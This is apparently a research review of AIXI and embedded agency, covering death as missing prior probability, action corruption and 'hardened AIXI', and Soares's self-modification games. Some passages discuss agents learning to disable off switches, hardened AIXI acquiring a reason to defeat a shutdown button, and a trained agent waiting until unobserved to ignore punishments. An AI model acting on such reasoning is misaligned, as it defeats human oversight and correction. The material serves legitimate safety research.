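Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, developed a theory of death from the probability that AIXI's prior, a semimeasure, leaves unassigned. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, they define

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e given h and a)

and interpret L as the probability that the agent dies at this step. An agent chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

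They then compare this with a more familiar picture, in which a dead agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept forever. If the reward in that state is zero, every policy has the same value under both definitions, because a missing reward and a reward of zero add the same amount to a sum. The difference between the first two rows of the table therefore does not change the value AIXI assigns to any policy, provided that the zeros on the wire also stand for zero reward. The result assumes that the agent weights each reward by the probability of living to receive it. Hutter's original formula instead weights the total by the probability of reaching the final step m, so a life that ends even one step early adds nothing to the value, however much reward it contained.

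Because death is worth zero, whether the agent avoids or seeks it depends on the range of its rewards. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows the true environment. If all rewards are zero or more, and at least one available action has a value other than zero, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, the agent takes one. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this to make an agent that destroys itself once it is clever enough to find a way, but they concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

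Neither theorem covers the usual case, in which an action might cause death but is not certain to. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 then has a value of 1, and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent chooses action 2 instead.

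Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability means death, and know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. It comes from programs that stop printing for any reason, including getting stuck in an endless search that has nothing to do with the agent's death. No algorithm can identify and remove all such programs. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and having the agent assume the worst continuation that its range of rewards allows.

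| Policy | Silence is death, rewards 1 and 2 | Silence is death, rewards −2 and −1 | Silence is ignorance, rewards 1 and 2 | Silence is ignorance, rewards −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 4/3 | −5/3 |

On the ignorance reading, subtracting 3 lowers both values by 3 and changes no decision. However, the agent now takes the risk on either scale. It assumes it will receive at least the lowest possible reward at every step after the silence begins, which is the belief in its own survival that critics object to. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the two readings agree. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, so assuming the worst case needs a separate defense.

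### Why a survivor grows confident

AIXI does not know its environment, so Martin and colleagues also ask what it learns about its chance of dying. In a computable environment that never ends, AIXI's estimate of that chance goes to zero, as it should. But the estimate also goes to zero in a computable environment that can end, whatever sequence of actions the agent takes.

This happens because every risky environment μ has a safe twin, which rescales μ's probabilities for the next percept so that they add up to one. Whenever AIXI survives a step at which μ gave death a positive probability, the twin gave the observed percept a higher probability than μ did, so it gains weight relative to μ. Only AIXI's death could raise μ's weight relative to the twin's, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. The twin gains weight in this way for any Bayesian agent of this kind whose hypotheses include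 it. The proof that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero also uses AIXI's simplicity prior and applies Solomonoff's convergence theorem to the twin.

Suppose that μ gives a 10% chance of death at every step, and that rescaling takes ten extra bits to describe, so that μ starts with about 1,000 times the weight of its twin. Each step survived multiplies the odds in favor of μ by 0.9. The odds are even after 66 steps, and after 100 steps they are about 38 to 1 in favor of the twin. With a constant risk like this, the chance of living forever is zero, so no reasoner reaches the limit, but the odds in favor of μ still fall with each step a reasoner survives.

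This isn't obviously a mistake, though it looks like a delusion and Martin and colleagues call it counterintuitive. Someone who survives 100 trigger pulls at Russian roulette should also suspect that the gun was never loaded. In this model, AIXI lacks evidence of what happened to others who took the same risk.

The estimate can stay high for actions that AIXI never takes. In another of the paper's examples, one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is certainly fatal. AIXI never jumps, so the environment with the deadly cliff and an otherwise identical one with a harmless cliff predict the same percepts, and their relative odds never change. In the paper's words, "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". If AIXI starts out with enough weight on the anvil being fatal, it leaves the anvil alone and keeps that belief for good. The theorems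 do not determine whether it starts out that way.

### Training with punishments

Xia's most practical idea is to leave AIXI's beliefs as they are and train its behavior. A human watches, lowers the reward a little whenever AIXI starts to lift the anvil, and raises it when AIXI moves away from a volcano. Rob objects that some dangers give no warning. A robot that searches for lost mountain climbers can't just avoid cliffs, and the programmers don't know every hazard. Xia replies that Solomonoff induction is best at generalizing. If AIXI has seen eight deadly things produce an "ow" as they came near, it will predict the ninth quite well.

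Rob gives three answers. AIXI would learn what its programmers consider deadly, so it would expect no punishment for a hazard they fail to notice. It would also learn to fear only small, brief punishments, which might not deter it if it suspects there is a large reward at the foot of the cliff. Finally, it would notice that the punishments come when a human hand is near the button, so a good Bayesian would wait until nobody was watching, approach the edge, and find that nothing bad happened.

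Xia tries to answer the point about small punishments by making them grow as AIXI nears the edge. To have the effect of death, the expected punishment would need to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn. In the anvil example, that is 500, a thousand times what AIXI earns per step. Rob accepts that this might keep AIXI off the cliff but expects fear of the punishment to dominate everything else it does. Xia's proposal also relies on a human tricking an excellent predictor into expecting a punishment that would never come.

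The objections about the programmers' knowledge and the hand near the button apply to any agent that maximizes a reward from a human, whatever its prior. A naturalized agent with the same button would notice the hand too, but it would have its own reason to avoid the cliff, so its trainers wouldn't have to give it a false one. The training argument is therefore only as strong as the claim that AIXI can't learn about death from ordinary evidence.

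### Learning from cameras and other robots

The main reply to that claim is Hutter's view that the agent will model its body by watching itself through a camera. The commenter who reported this view added that AIXI would learn about all of its hardware "except perhaps the part that produces and stores those action bits", which is the part the anvil hits. Still, AIXI could learn that a robot with a broken motor gets less reward, and extrapolate to a robot with everything broken. Rob doubts that it would, because AIXI might expect to be able to act on the world in some other way once its clumsy body was gone. Another commenter pointed out that a Solomonoff predictor should weigh such evidence better than people do, and that religious people who believe in a better place don't drop anvils on their heads to get there.

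One commenter proposed running a single AIXI on machines in several cities that share their data. When somebody destroys the machine in New York, that part of AIXI's input goes blank and its commands there stop having any effect. After a few such losses, AIXI can predict what would happen if every machine were destroyed. It would expect blank input and no further influence on its rewards, which is enough to make it protect the machines.

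A version with separate robots is closer to the anvil problem. Here each AIXItl can plug into the others and read what they observe. An anvil crushes one of them, and the rest read garbage from its socket. Any program that predicts a surviving robot's data needs a routine for what a crushed robot sends. Applying the same routine to the survivor's own data adds almost nothing to the program's length, while a separate routine that exempts the survivor takes extra bits. So the data can favor programs that predict the robot's death, although it has never died. This only works if the shortest program treats the robot's own data as one more socket, and the overwriting of actions is some reason to doubt that it does. AIXItl also cannot include a full model of another AIXItl among its hypotheses, so it would have to use a rough one.

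Engineers could also demonstrate the danger with interference that does no lasting harm. Wyeth thinks a version of AIXI that recomputes its own past actions could learn from such demonstrations.

### What a bridge prior would predict

For a bridge prior, the routines in the table are bridges. The universe contains the anvil and the chip, and under its laws the anvil crushes the chip. A bridge that reads the numbers arriving at the chip yields no data after that, so the reasoner expects its experiences to end. But the debris bridge and the imaginary camera are also bridges, and without further restrictions they get much the same weight as the corresponding programs in Solomonoff induction. Having separate terms for laws and bridges does not by itself give the bridge prior an advantage here.

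It needs additional assumptions to predict death with confidence. A bridge must be able to stop producing data, so P has to be a semimeasure. A bridge must also end at a physical object that does the reasoning, which rules out reading data from debris or from a camera that doesn't exist. This second requirement comes from the critics and is still imprecise. A precise version would also have to cover repairs. If engineers load a backup into a new chip a year after the accident, a bridge to the old chip never produces data again, while a bridge to whatever chip runs the program resumes after what seems to the robot like no time at all. A robot that has never broken down has no data to choose between the two bridges.

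With those assumptions, the bridge prior could give death a probability close to one before the robot has seen anything break. If the restricted prior takes 100 bits to specify, dominance guarantees only that Solomonoff induction gives death at least about 2^(−100) of that probability, which is far too little to stop the experiment. The actual probability may be much higher, as the table suggests, but no theorem provides it.

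The bridge prior also represents what happens after the agent's death. Bensinger objected in the comments that even a halting program predicts the end of everything, not a world that goes on without AIXI. A commenter replied that a program can model an entire universe, including times when the agent isn't there. The program in the first row does this if it keeps simulating the laboratory while it waits for the camera. AIXI makes no use of that part of the simulation, because its choices depend only on the rewards that reach it. Modeling the world after death matters in an example from the same discussion, where a spacecraft's AI can save the Earth by crashing into an asteroid. With non-negative rewards, an AIXI that understood death perfectly would refuse as long as it expected any further reward. An agent that cared about the Earth would need a correct picture of a world without itself to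 see that the crash was worthwhile.

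## Electrodes and radiation: predicting interference with one's own decisions

A robot can learn from interference that it survives, though not from an anvil that destroys it. When surgeons put an electrode into a patient's brain and the patient's behavior changes, the patient can conclude that thinking is a physical process. Engineers could interfere with a robot's chip in the same way, and radiation could do it by accident. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example he credits to the AI researcher Samuel Alexander. In some rooms the radiation flips bits in the chip and makes the robot misbehave. Wyeth argues that ordinary AIXI would never learn to stay out of these rooms, because it would keep going back in, each time planning to "just behave properly". He uses the term "action corruption" for interference that makes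 an agent perform a different action from the one it chose.

### Taking over the controller

Defining AIXI as the best policy determines what it does only after histories that its own choices could have produced. Wyeth and Hutter mention in a footnote that the usual condition for choosing the best action may technically be ignored after any other history. A separate rule therefore has to specify what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen. The obvious rule is to take the log of past actions as given and choose the best next action.

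Wyeth compares an agent with this rule to a person who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. Having seen both the buttons pressed and the screen, the viewer can learn from the friend's mistakes how the game responds to each button, but not whether they will press the buttons they intend to. AIXI learns from its corrupted actions in the same way. It plans its future actions and never predicts them, so past corruption doesn't lower its confidence that it will act as planned.

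If a damaged wire swaps two commands on their way to the motors, the log still contains the commands that AIXI chose, and AIXI can learn the swap like any other rule of its environment. The AIXI specialist whom Bensinger consulted gave an example of this kind, an environment in which action 1 has the effect of action 2 after step 718. An electrode inside the chip, however, can change the choice before the log records it. The log then matches what the motors did, and nothing in it shows what the undisturbed program would have chosen.

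### Recomputing past choices

Hutter had long told Wyeth that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head, and Wyeth had doubted it. They eventually noticed that they were assuming different rules for what AIXI does after actions it would not have chosen. The repair they worked out makes the agent ignore its log. Let π be a version of AIXI that always breaks ties between equally good actions in the same way. From the percepts alone, the agent computes the actions that π would have chosen at every step so far:

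a*_1 = π(empty history), and a*_t = π(a*_1 e_1 … a*_{t−1} e_{t−1}).

The repaired agent then chooses a*_t, whatever the log contains:

π_off(a_1 e_1 … a_{t−1} e_{t−1}) = a*_t.

Wyeth now calls this agent hardened AIXI, after the hardening of electronics against radiation. As long as nothing interferes, the log and the recomputed actions agree, and hardened AIXI does exactly what AIXI does. Approximating its choice at step t takes roughly t times as long as approximating AIXI's, but both problems belong to the same class of uncomputable problems.

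Wyeth suggests that people may work in a similar way. We see our hands move and hear our own words, but these are percepts, and we may reconstruct the choices behind them afterward. He admits that this argument is far from rigorous.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) used a related check earlier, for another purpose, in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. They study environments that simulate the agent and reward it for what it would do in situations that may never arise. Their "reality check" makes an agent compare the actions in its history with those it would have chosen. If it finds a mismatch, it repeats its first action forever. They prove that the check never changes what the agent does in an ordinary environment, because no mismatch can occur there. But an electrode would cause a mismatch, and the agent would then repeat its first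 action forever. Hardened AIXI instead continues to act and learns from the mismatch.

### The equivalence theorem

Let f(a′ | a, past) be the probability that the robot performs a′ after choosing a. This probability may depend on the percepts and performed actions so far. Let μ be the environment, which responds to the performed actions. We can then define a second environment that includes the corruption:

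μ_f(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ μ(e_1…e_t ‖ a′_1…a′_t) · f(a′_1 | a_1, past) · … · f(a′_t | a_t, past),

where the sum runs over all sequences of performed actions a′_1…a′_t. An agent in μ_f has full control of its choices, but the world sometimes swaps them for others.

Wyeth's theorem compares hardened AIXI in μ, with f corrupting its actions, with ordinary AIXI in μ_f, with no other interference. Both receive any given series of percepts with the same probability. Because percepts include rewards, their expected total rewards are also equal:

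V(hardened AIXI corrupted by f, in μ) = V(AIXI, in μ_f).

The proof takes a few lines. The probability that the corrupted agent performs a′_1…a′_t and receives e_1…e_t is a product with two factors per step. One factor is the chance that μ returns the percept e_i. The other is the chance that the robot performs a′_i, which is a sum over everything the agent might have chosen:

Σ_{a_i} f(a′_i | a_i, past) · (probability that the agent chooses a_i).

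Hardened AIXI chooses a*_i with certainty, whatever the log contains, so only the term f(a′_i | a*_i, past) remains. Summing the products over all sequences of performed actions gives the formula for μ_f, with a* in place of a. Ordinary AIXI in μ_f chooses these same actions when it receives these percepts, so it receives them with the same probability.

The argument fails for ordinary AIXI in μ because AIXI's choice at step i depends on the corrupted actions in its log. The choice can therefore differ between sequences a′, so the sum no longer matches the formula for μ_f.

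### Two rooms

Suppose a robot makes two choices a day, each between action 1 and action 2. It makes the first in a shielded corridor, where action 1 takes it into a hot room and action 2 into a cool room. It makes the second in the room it entered, where action 1 bags a piece of waste and action 2 spills it. Bagging earns a reward of 1 in the hot room and 0.8 in the cool room, and spilling earns 0. Radiation in the hot room flips the robot's choice with probability 0.4.

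The robot already knows the cool room. It then spends ten days in the hot room and chooses to bag the waste every time, but the radiation flips four of these choices.

| | Ordinary AIXI | Hardened AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it considers for the ten days | Bagged 6 times, spilled 4 times | Chose to bag 10 times |
| Rewards for these actions | 1 for each bagging, 0 for each spill | 1 on six days, 0 on four |
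| What it learns about the hot room | Bagging always pays 1 | Choosing to bag pays 1 about 60% of the time |
| Reward it expects there in the long run | 1 | 0.6 |
| Room it settles on | Hot | Cool |
| Average reward it then receives | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Ordinary AIXI correctly predicts the rewards for bagging and spilling. Its only error is about which of the two it will do tomorrow, and it keeps making this error however many times it spills.

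The theorem is easy to check by hand for one day in the hot room. Hardened AIXI chooses to bag, so it earns 1 with probability 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6. In μ_f, the action "bag" also yields 1 with probability 0.6.

Hardened AIXI needs more than ten days to change rooms if it starts out skeptical of high flip rates. Suppose it considers only flip rates of 10% and 40%, and gives the first a thousand times the weight of the second. Ten days with four flips multiply the odds in favor of 40% by (0.6/0.9)^6 · (0.4/0.1)^4, or about 22. After 20 days with eight flips, the odds in favor of 40% are about 1 to 2. The expected reward in the hot room has then fallen just below 0.8, so the robot moves to the cool room unless it wants to gather more evidence.

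Hardened AIXI can also exploit very reliable interference. If the radiation flipped nine choices in ten, the robot could learn to choose "spill" in the hot room. It would then bag the waste 90% of the time and earn an average of 0.9 a day. Ordinary AIXI would keep choosing "bag" and earn an average of 0.1.

The robot can learn this much from rewards alone. A camera that shows the robot's own arm also lets it see that it lost the reward because it spilled the waste, not because the bag tore. If flips become more frequent as a radiation meter's reading rises, one short rule covers every room, and the robot can avoid a more radioactive room that it has never entered. Wyeth expects an agent that has experienced harmless tampering to extrapolate in the same way and infer that an anvil would permanently corrupt its actions. Ignoring the log discards information about what spilling does, but by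 a corollary of the theorem, agents lose nothing if their percepts show every action actually performed. The camera doesn't help ordinary AIXI, because the picture of the arm always agrees with the log.

The camera could also mislead hardened AIXI. The physics of the chip determines how the arm moves on ordinary days too, so the agent might conclude that its choices never have any effect. Wyeth thinks this is unlikely, because AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from physics, while the agent computes a* exactly. Suppose that a physical model gives each movement in the corridor a probability of 99%, and the hypothesis "the arm does what I choose" gives it 100%. The second hypothesis then gains about 0.0145 bits per movement, and a thousand movements multiply its odds by more than 20,000. In the hot room, the second hypothesis fails at the first flip. The agent therefore learns where it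 controls its arm. Besides, a hypothesis under which choices have no effect adds the same amount to every action's expected reward, so it can't change which action is best.

### What the result does for each side

The repair needs no bridge hypotheses and leaves AIXI's prior unchanged. The theorem also holds for any deterministic policy in place of π, including one that plans with a bridge prior, so it doesn't favor either prior. But it shows that at least part of a failure critics attribute to Solomonoff induction comes from the rule for reading the log, and that a planner with a bridge prior could make the same mistake if it accepted its log.

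Wyeth takes the theorem to mean that hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable action corruption. This is right in the sense in which AIXI itself is optimal, but the theorem only shows that two expected rewards are equal, and both could be low. Like AIXI, hardened AIXI also generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes, a limit that Leike and Hutter describe. If the robot leaves a room after an unlucky week, it may never go back and learn that flips are rare there.

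The equation between the two rewards holds for any f, but AIXI can learn about the corruption only if μ_f is among its hypotheses, which it is if a computation can approximate both μ and f from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI generally can't be approximated from below. So if a second AIXI decided when to switch on the electrode, the true environment could be missing from the first AIXI's hypotheses.

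In other cases the interference depends on what the agent would do elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built a small environment in which an agent chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation. If it chooses reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would cheat in the simulation. If so, the supervisor replaces the agent's action with "abort", and the agent loses 3 points. The function f in Wyeth's theorem takes only the present choice and the past as input, so it cannot depend directly on the rest of the policy. A supervisor could still get this information by running the agent's program, but not for AIXI, which is incomputable.

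The agent must also compute a* exactly and remember its percepts correctly. In the hot room, the radiation hits the chip that recomputes a*. If an error changes only today's choice, f can describe it, and recomputing a* in the corridor tomorrow will reveal it. A flipped bit in a stored camera image is more serious, because every later recomputation starts from the wrong percepts. The theorem doesn't cover this case, which resembles the pill that erases the memory of yesterday.

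Wyeth concedes that hardened AIXI can learn about its own embodiment only through the effects of interference on its performance. It may be unable to suspect that it is part of the universe just from observing that computers exist, though he isn't sure of this and can't think of a case in which it would be a defect in practice. One possible case is a robot that has watched other robots fail in hot rooms and would be ruined by its own first visit to one. The shortest program may treat the observer like the other robots, as with the linked robots that saw an anvil crush one of them, but nobody has proved that hardened AIXI would give such a program enough weight before that visit. A bridge prior that ties experience to a physical chip might do better here.

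Hardened AIXI also seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, in which a reasoner draws conclusions from its own existence or its place among similar observers. For example, a robot might conclude that it probably belongs to the larger of two batches of identical robots. Wyeth doesn't know whether this limitation matters in practice. Wyeth may also be conceding too much, since Solomonoff induction can spread its weight over programs that read different copies' cameras. But it has no way to treat the copies' decisions as its own. Wyeth has since studied an agent that handles most corruption without this repair by using a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

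### When the interference is a person with an off switch

Practical learning algorithms differ on the same point as the two versions of AIXI. Langlois and Everitt tested four such algorithms on two small grid worlds. In one, the agent passes a bottle of whisky on the way to its goal. Drinking it brings a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. In the other, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch.

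| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes |

Q-learning values each situation as if the agent will take the best available action next, as do the "max" signs in AIXI's formula. It therefore doesn't account for the fact that a drunk agent won't take that action. Virtual Sarsa makes nearly the same assumption, since it values situations by the actions its policy would choose. Empirical Sarsa uses the actions the agent actually performs, and evolution strategies use only a policy's total reward. Langlois and Everitt explain that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it could observe its action before the modification. Hardened AIXI gets the same information by recomputing its choices.

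The algorithms that protect themselves from whisky also protect themselves from their supervisor. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong try to prevent this. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A robot that learns to expect these shutdowns will prefer to stay indoors. They therefore impose the interruption on the robot's actions, so that the robot seems to have decided to stop, and they want it to behave as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that this is possible even for an ideal, uncomputable agent that learns to behave optimally in all deterministic computable environments.

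These designers want the agent to plan to "just behave properly" next time. Hardened AIXI would notice that the shutdowns don't match its recomputed choices, learn that they reduce its reward, and have a reason to disable the button. So the repair helps against radiation but is dangerous in a robot that people may need to stop. According to Langlois and Everitt, an algorithm can behave well in both grid worlds only if the designer chooses, for each kind of interference, whether it counts as part of the world. A designer of hardened AIXI could perhaps do the same by accepting the log for button presses and recomputing everything else, but the theorem doesn't cover this mixed agent.

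### Upgrades

Some interference is helpful. If an expert sometimes overrides the robot with better actions, f describes the expert just as it describes radiation, and hardened AIXI can learn to seek the expert's help. But the ideal agent already computes a* exactly, so a faster chip wouldn't improve its reasoning, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent would want one.

A real robot would compute an approximation that improves with more computing power. Wyeth thinks that a robot using some approximations might, after an upgrade, regard its earlier, worse actions as corrupted. Suppose a robot with a new chip recomputes last year's choices and finds that 3% differ from the actions its camera recorded, but finds no mismatches since the upgrade. It could conclude that its actions go wrong less often on better hardware and look for a third chip. Before the upgrade, it would have had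 no such evidence, because its recomputed choices would have matched the original ones unless it spent more time on the recomputation than on the original decision. Wyeth hasn't been able to prove that any approximation behaves this way, since successive approximations may be unstable.

One commenter argued that upgrades are harder to predict than damage, because an agent can model a weaker version of itself but can't work out what a version ten times as capable would do. After several rounds of upgrades, it would have only rough trends to rely on. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases, and said it is an open question whether hardened AIXI can pursue more computing power.

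Rough trends may be enough for some decisions. In a 2015 email quoted in *self modeling and motivated value selection*, Benja Fallenstein describes an idea from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. If an agent's average score has risen after every hardware upgrade, a simple statistical model can predict that the next upgrade will raise it again, even if the model is far too small to simulate the agent. This method requires a history of upgrades, just as the clean-up robot needs a history of flipped choices, and it would not help the agent foresee that an upgrade will change its goals. AIXI Labs, a safety research group that announced its launch in July 2026 and includes Wyeth, lists among its open questions how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

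## Two games that require an agent to change its own program

Radiation, electrodes and upgrades all change a robot's program from outside. In 2014, Soares devised two games in which a robot does well only if it changes its own program, or at least controls how much computing it does. Soares used them to argue that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited program length and running time, would not be an ideal agent even if somebody could build it.

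### The Precommitment game

This game takes place in Botworld, a simulator in which robots move around a grid and each robot's program sits in the numbered registers of a small computer. The grid in this game has two cells. The player's robot starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and a robot called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. After five steps, the player scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold. Omega has shields that the player's robot can't break in time, but it will swap its cargo for the $1 if it can be sure that the player's robot will keep its side of the bargain.

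Simulating the player's program would take too much computation, so Omega only looks at the first eight registers. Three of these hold the current program, the input and the output. Of the other five, one must be empty and one must hold the command to drop the cargo. The last three must hold small programs that wait for the next step, issue the command, and wait again. After the second wait, the robot may run any program.

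| Step | What the player's robot must do | What Omega does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move right | Waits |
| 2 | Put the required contents into its first eight registers | Checks the registers |
| 3 | Drop its $1 | Drops its $100 |
| 4 | Lift the $100 | Can take the $1 |
| 5 | Move left | Has no further part |

Soares published the game with a short program that does all this. The program learns nothing and follows a fixed list of commands, but it scores $100.

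Suppose the robot runs AIXItl, with its output connected to the output register, and plays the game repeatedly with its memory intact. AIXItl's outputs can move the robot and lift or drop cargo, but they can't change the other registers, which hold AIXItl's own code and don't match the pattern. No output can make Omega trade, even by accident, so AIXItl never scores more than $1, whatever its limits l and t are and however long it trains. AIXI couldn't win either, in a version of Botworld that allowed uncomputable programs.

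AIXItl may predict perfectly throughout the game. After enough rounds, it can predict that Omega will keep its cargo whatever the robot does. If it watched other robots play, it could learn which register contents make Omega trade. But none of the outputs it can choose from wins, and neither this knowledge nor a bridge prior would change that, so the game is evidence about the output channel rather than the prior.

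Anyone can invent a game that one particular agent loses. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes the extreme case, an environment that reads the agent's code and gives one program a reward of 0 forever and all others a reward of 1. Because of such environments, no agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. Precommitment is fairer because Omega trades with any robot that has the right register contents.

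Soares was challenging Hutter's result that AIXItl is better than any other algorithm with the same limits on length and time. One commenter pointed out that the result covers only algorithms whose performance can be proved in some formal system. Even with that restriction, the result assumes that an agent affects the world only through its outputs, which isn't true in Precommitment.

### Letting the agent write programs

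The obvious fix is to connect AIXItl's output to all its registers. Soares objected that the machine would then be AIXItl for only one step. After that it would run whatever program it had written, so the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply, and the new program might not contain a model of its environment.

A commenter proposed a way around this, in which AIXItl becomes a virtual planner that observes the complete state of the robot's machine and whose actions are complete programs for that machine. A small fixed routine backs up the planner, runs the planner's program, and then restores the planner. To keep the robot from wrecking itself, the routine accepts only programs in a language in which every program eventually halts, gives them no access to the backup, and adds a command at the end of each to reload it. Omega's rule seems to allow this, because the robot can use its other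 registers freely and can run anything after the second wait. The planner could write the required contents at step 2, with the backup stored in a later register, and regain control in time to lift the $100.

This machine has AIXItl's prior and planning rule, and it has a winning action. Its inventor conceded that the planner still wouldn't understand that it might die and couldn't control its backup, which the environment could damage. Soares agreed that some variant of this kind could probably be made useful, but thought this was a backwards way to study self-modification when researchers could use models designed for the purpose.

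Another commenter compared the link between AIXItl and the robot's body to a router. If a router can't transmit the command "move right", even the most intelligent program can't move right, but that doesn't make the program less intelligent. They added that people would also lose Precommitment, since nobody can turn their brain into a fixed list of commands by force of will. Soares replied that human failure is no reason to expect less of an ideal agent. Both points seem correct, but only the first is relevant to the dispute about priors.

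An agent must choose the winning action, not just have it available. Another objection was that Soares's short program wins only because its designer knew the rules. An agent that can rewrite its registers but doesn't know the rules will probably turn itself into something useless before it finds out what Omega wants. This is true of both Cartesian and embedded agents, and the prior does matter here.

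AIXI's formula can represent a rewrite as an environment program in which whatever the agent writes into the registers takes over the motors. AIXI's later choices have no effect in this environment, so the value of writing a program is the reward that program goes on to earn. But before the first rewrite, the data fit this hypothesis no better than one in which writing to the registers does nothing, or one in which it is fatal.

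Suppose a robot has 1,000 rounds left, earns $1 per round by staying at home, and would earn $100 per round after a successful rewrite. If it has a backup and a failed attempt loses only one round's earnings, the attempt is worthwhile when its probability of success is above about 1 in 99,000. The hypothesis that the rewrite will work can then be about 16 bits longer than its rivals. If a failed attempt permanently ruins the robot's program, the probability must be above 1 in 100, so the hypothesis can be only 6 or 7 bits longer. A backup therefore makes up for a fairly bad prior. A prior that treats the registers as ordinary parts of a lawful world might assign the rewrite a higher probability from the start, especially if the robot has seen other machines run, but nobody has proved this.

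### The Heating Up game

In the second game, the robot's reward depends on how much it computes. The robot can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but to find out how to exploit it, the robot must run a long computation that warms its hardware. Omega can detect this heat and defects if and only if it is present. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If the robot exploits a cooperating Omega, the robot gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, each gets 1.

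*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives a later version in which a box of ten prizes replaces Omega. The box allows each agent one prize, but an agent can crack it open and take all ten by reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute and very hard to undo. The box has a thermometer and destroys its contents if the agent gets too hot.

| What happens | Reward in 2014 | Reward in 2015 |
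|---|---|---|
| The robot stays cool and takes the honest option | 2 | 1 |
| The robot stays cool and still manages to exploit | 3 | 10 |
| The robot heats up | 1 | 0 |

AIXItl runs through an enormous number of programs at every step, so it is always hot. It gets the lowest reward in both versions, even when it takes the honest option. It can't decide to compute less for a few steps, because how much it computes isn't one of its outputs.

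One commenter suggested that the robot could deliberately run hot in every round, so that Omega learns nothing from its temperature. If the robot exploits Omega in a fraction q of rounds, Omega gets 2(1 − q) on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Omega would do better to cooperate despite the heat as long as q is below one half. Soares answered that Omega openly follows a fixed rule in this game, and that an ideal agent should be able to win against such an opponent.

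Wyeth does not think Heating Up is a very good example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn how they affect the thermometer, just as it learns the effects of its other actions. If it doesn't control them, the problem is somewhat unfair, though the agent could still learn from experience to predict that it will overheat. Whether it has this control depends on which parts of the machine count as the agent. This is a good objection. Giving AIXItl an output that controls its computing speed would probably solve the older version of the game without changing the prior.

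Wyeth suggests a harder version, in which overheating damages the hardware so that the robot performs actions it didn't choose. This is the same problem as the radioactive room, except that the robot's own thinking causes the danger. Hardened AIXI could learn when the errors occur, so even this version tests how an agent treats its record of past actions rather than which worlds it considers likely.

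### A missing definition

Soares concluded more generally from such games in 2015 that researchers have precise definitions of the problems that Solomonoff induction and AIXI solve, but no definition of the corresponding problem for an agent inside its world. Without that definition, it is unclear what a better prior would be better at.

Solomonoff's problem is to predict the output of an unknown program M. Let M_t be the bit that M prints at step t, and let A_t be the probability that the predictor A gives to a 1. The predictor's score on M is

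S_M(A) = Σ_t [M_t · log A_t + (1 − M_t) · log(1 − A_t)].

One of the two terms is always zero, so this is log loss with a minus sign. The overall score weights every environment by its simplicity:

SI(A) = Σ_M 2^(−l(M)) · S_M(A).

The toy machine with four programs gives an example, scored here over the first four bits with logarithms to base 2. A predictor that always answers one half loses 4 bits on every program, so it scores −4 · 15/64, or about −0.94. A predictor that starts with the machine's own weights and updates them scores about −0.31, which is the best possible. A predictor that is certain of program A does perfectly on A and D but scores minus infinity overall, because it gives zero probability to bits that B and C print. The sum may not converge for infinitely long data, but Soares still considers it useful for comparing predictors.

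Shane Legg and Hutter defined a similar measure for agents in 2007:

LH(A) = Σ_M 2^(−l(M)) · R_M(A).

Here R_M(A) is the total reward that agent A collects in environment M, and the sum includes only environments in which every agent's total lies between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest score, apart from what Soares calls minor quibbles. One is that an AIXI that looks only h steps ahead will keep pressing a button indefinitely if pressing it gives a reward of −1 immediately, 10 after h steps, and −100 one step after that.

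Both measures treat A as a function that turns past inputs into a next output, and a function has no temperature or registers. If two robots always choose the same actions, one after a little computing and the other after an enormous search, they get the same Legg-Hutter score, although only one of them gets a reward from the box of prizes. No environment M in the sum can represent this difference. A reader suggested including the robot's temperature in its observations. Soares replied that an agent with a high score might then succeed, but that the score gives us no reason to expect it.

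### Three open questions

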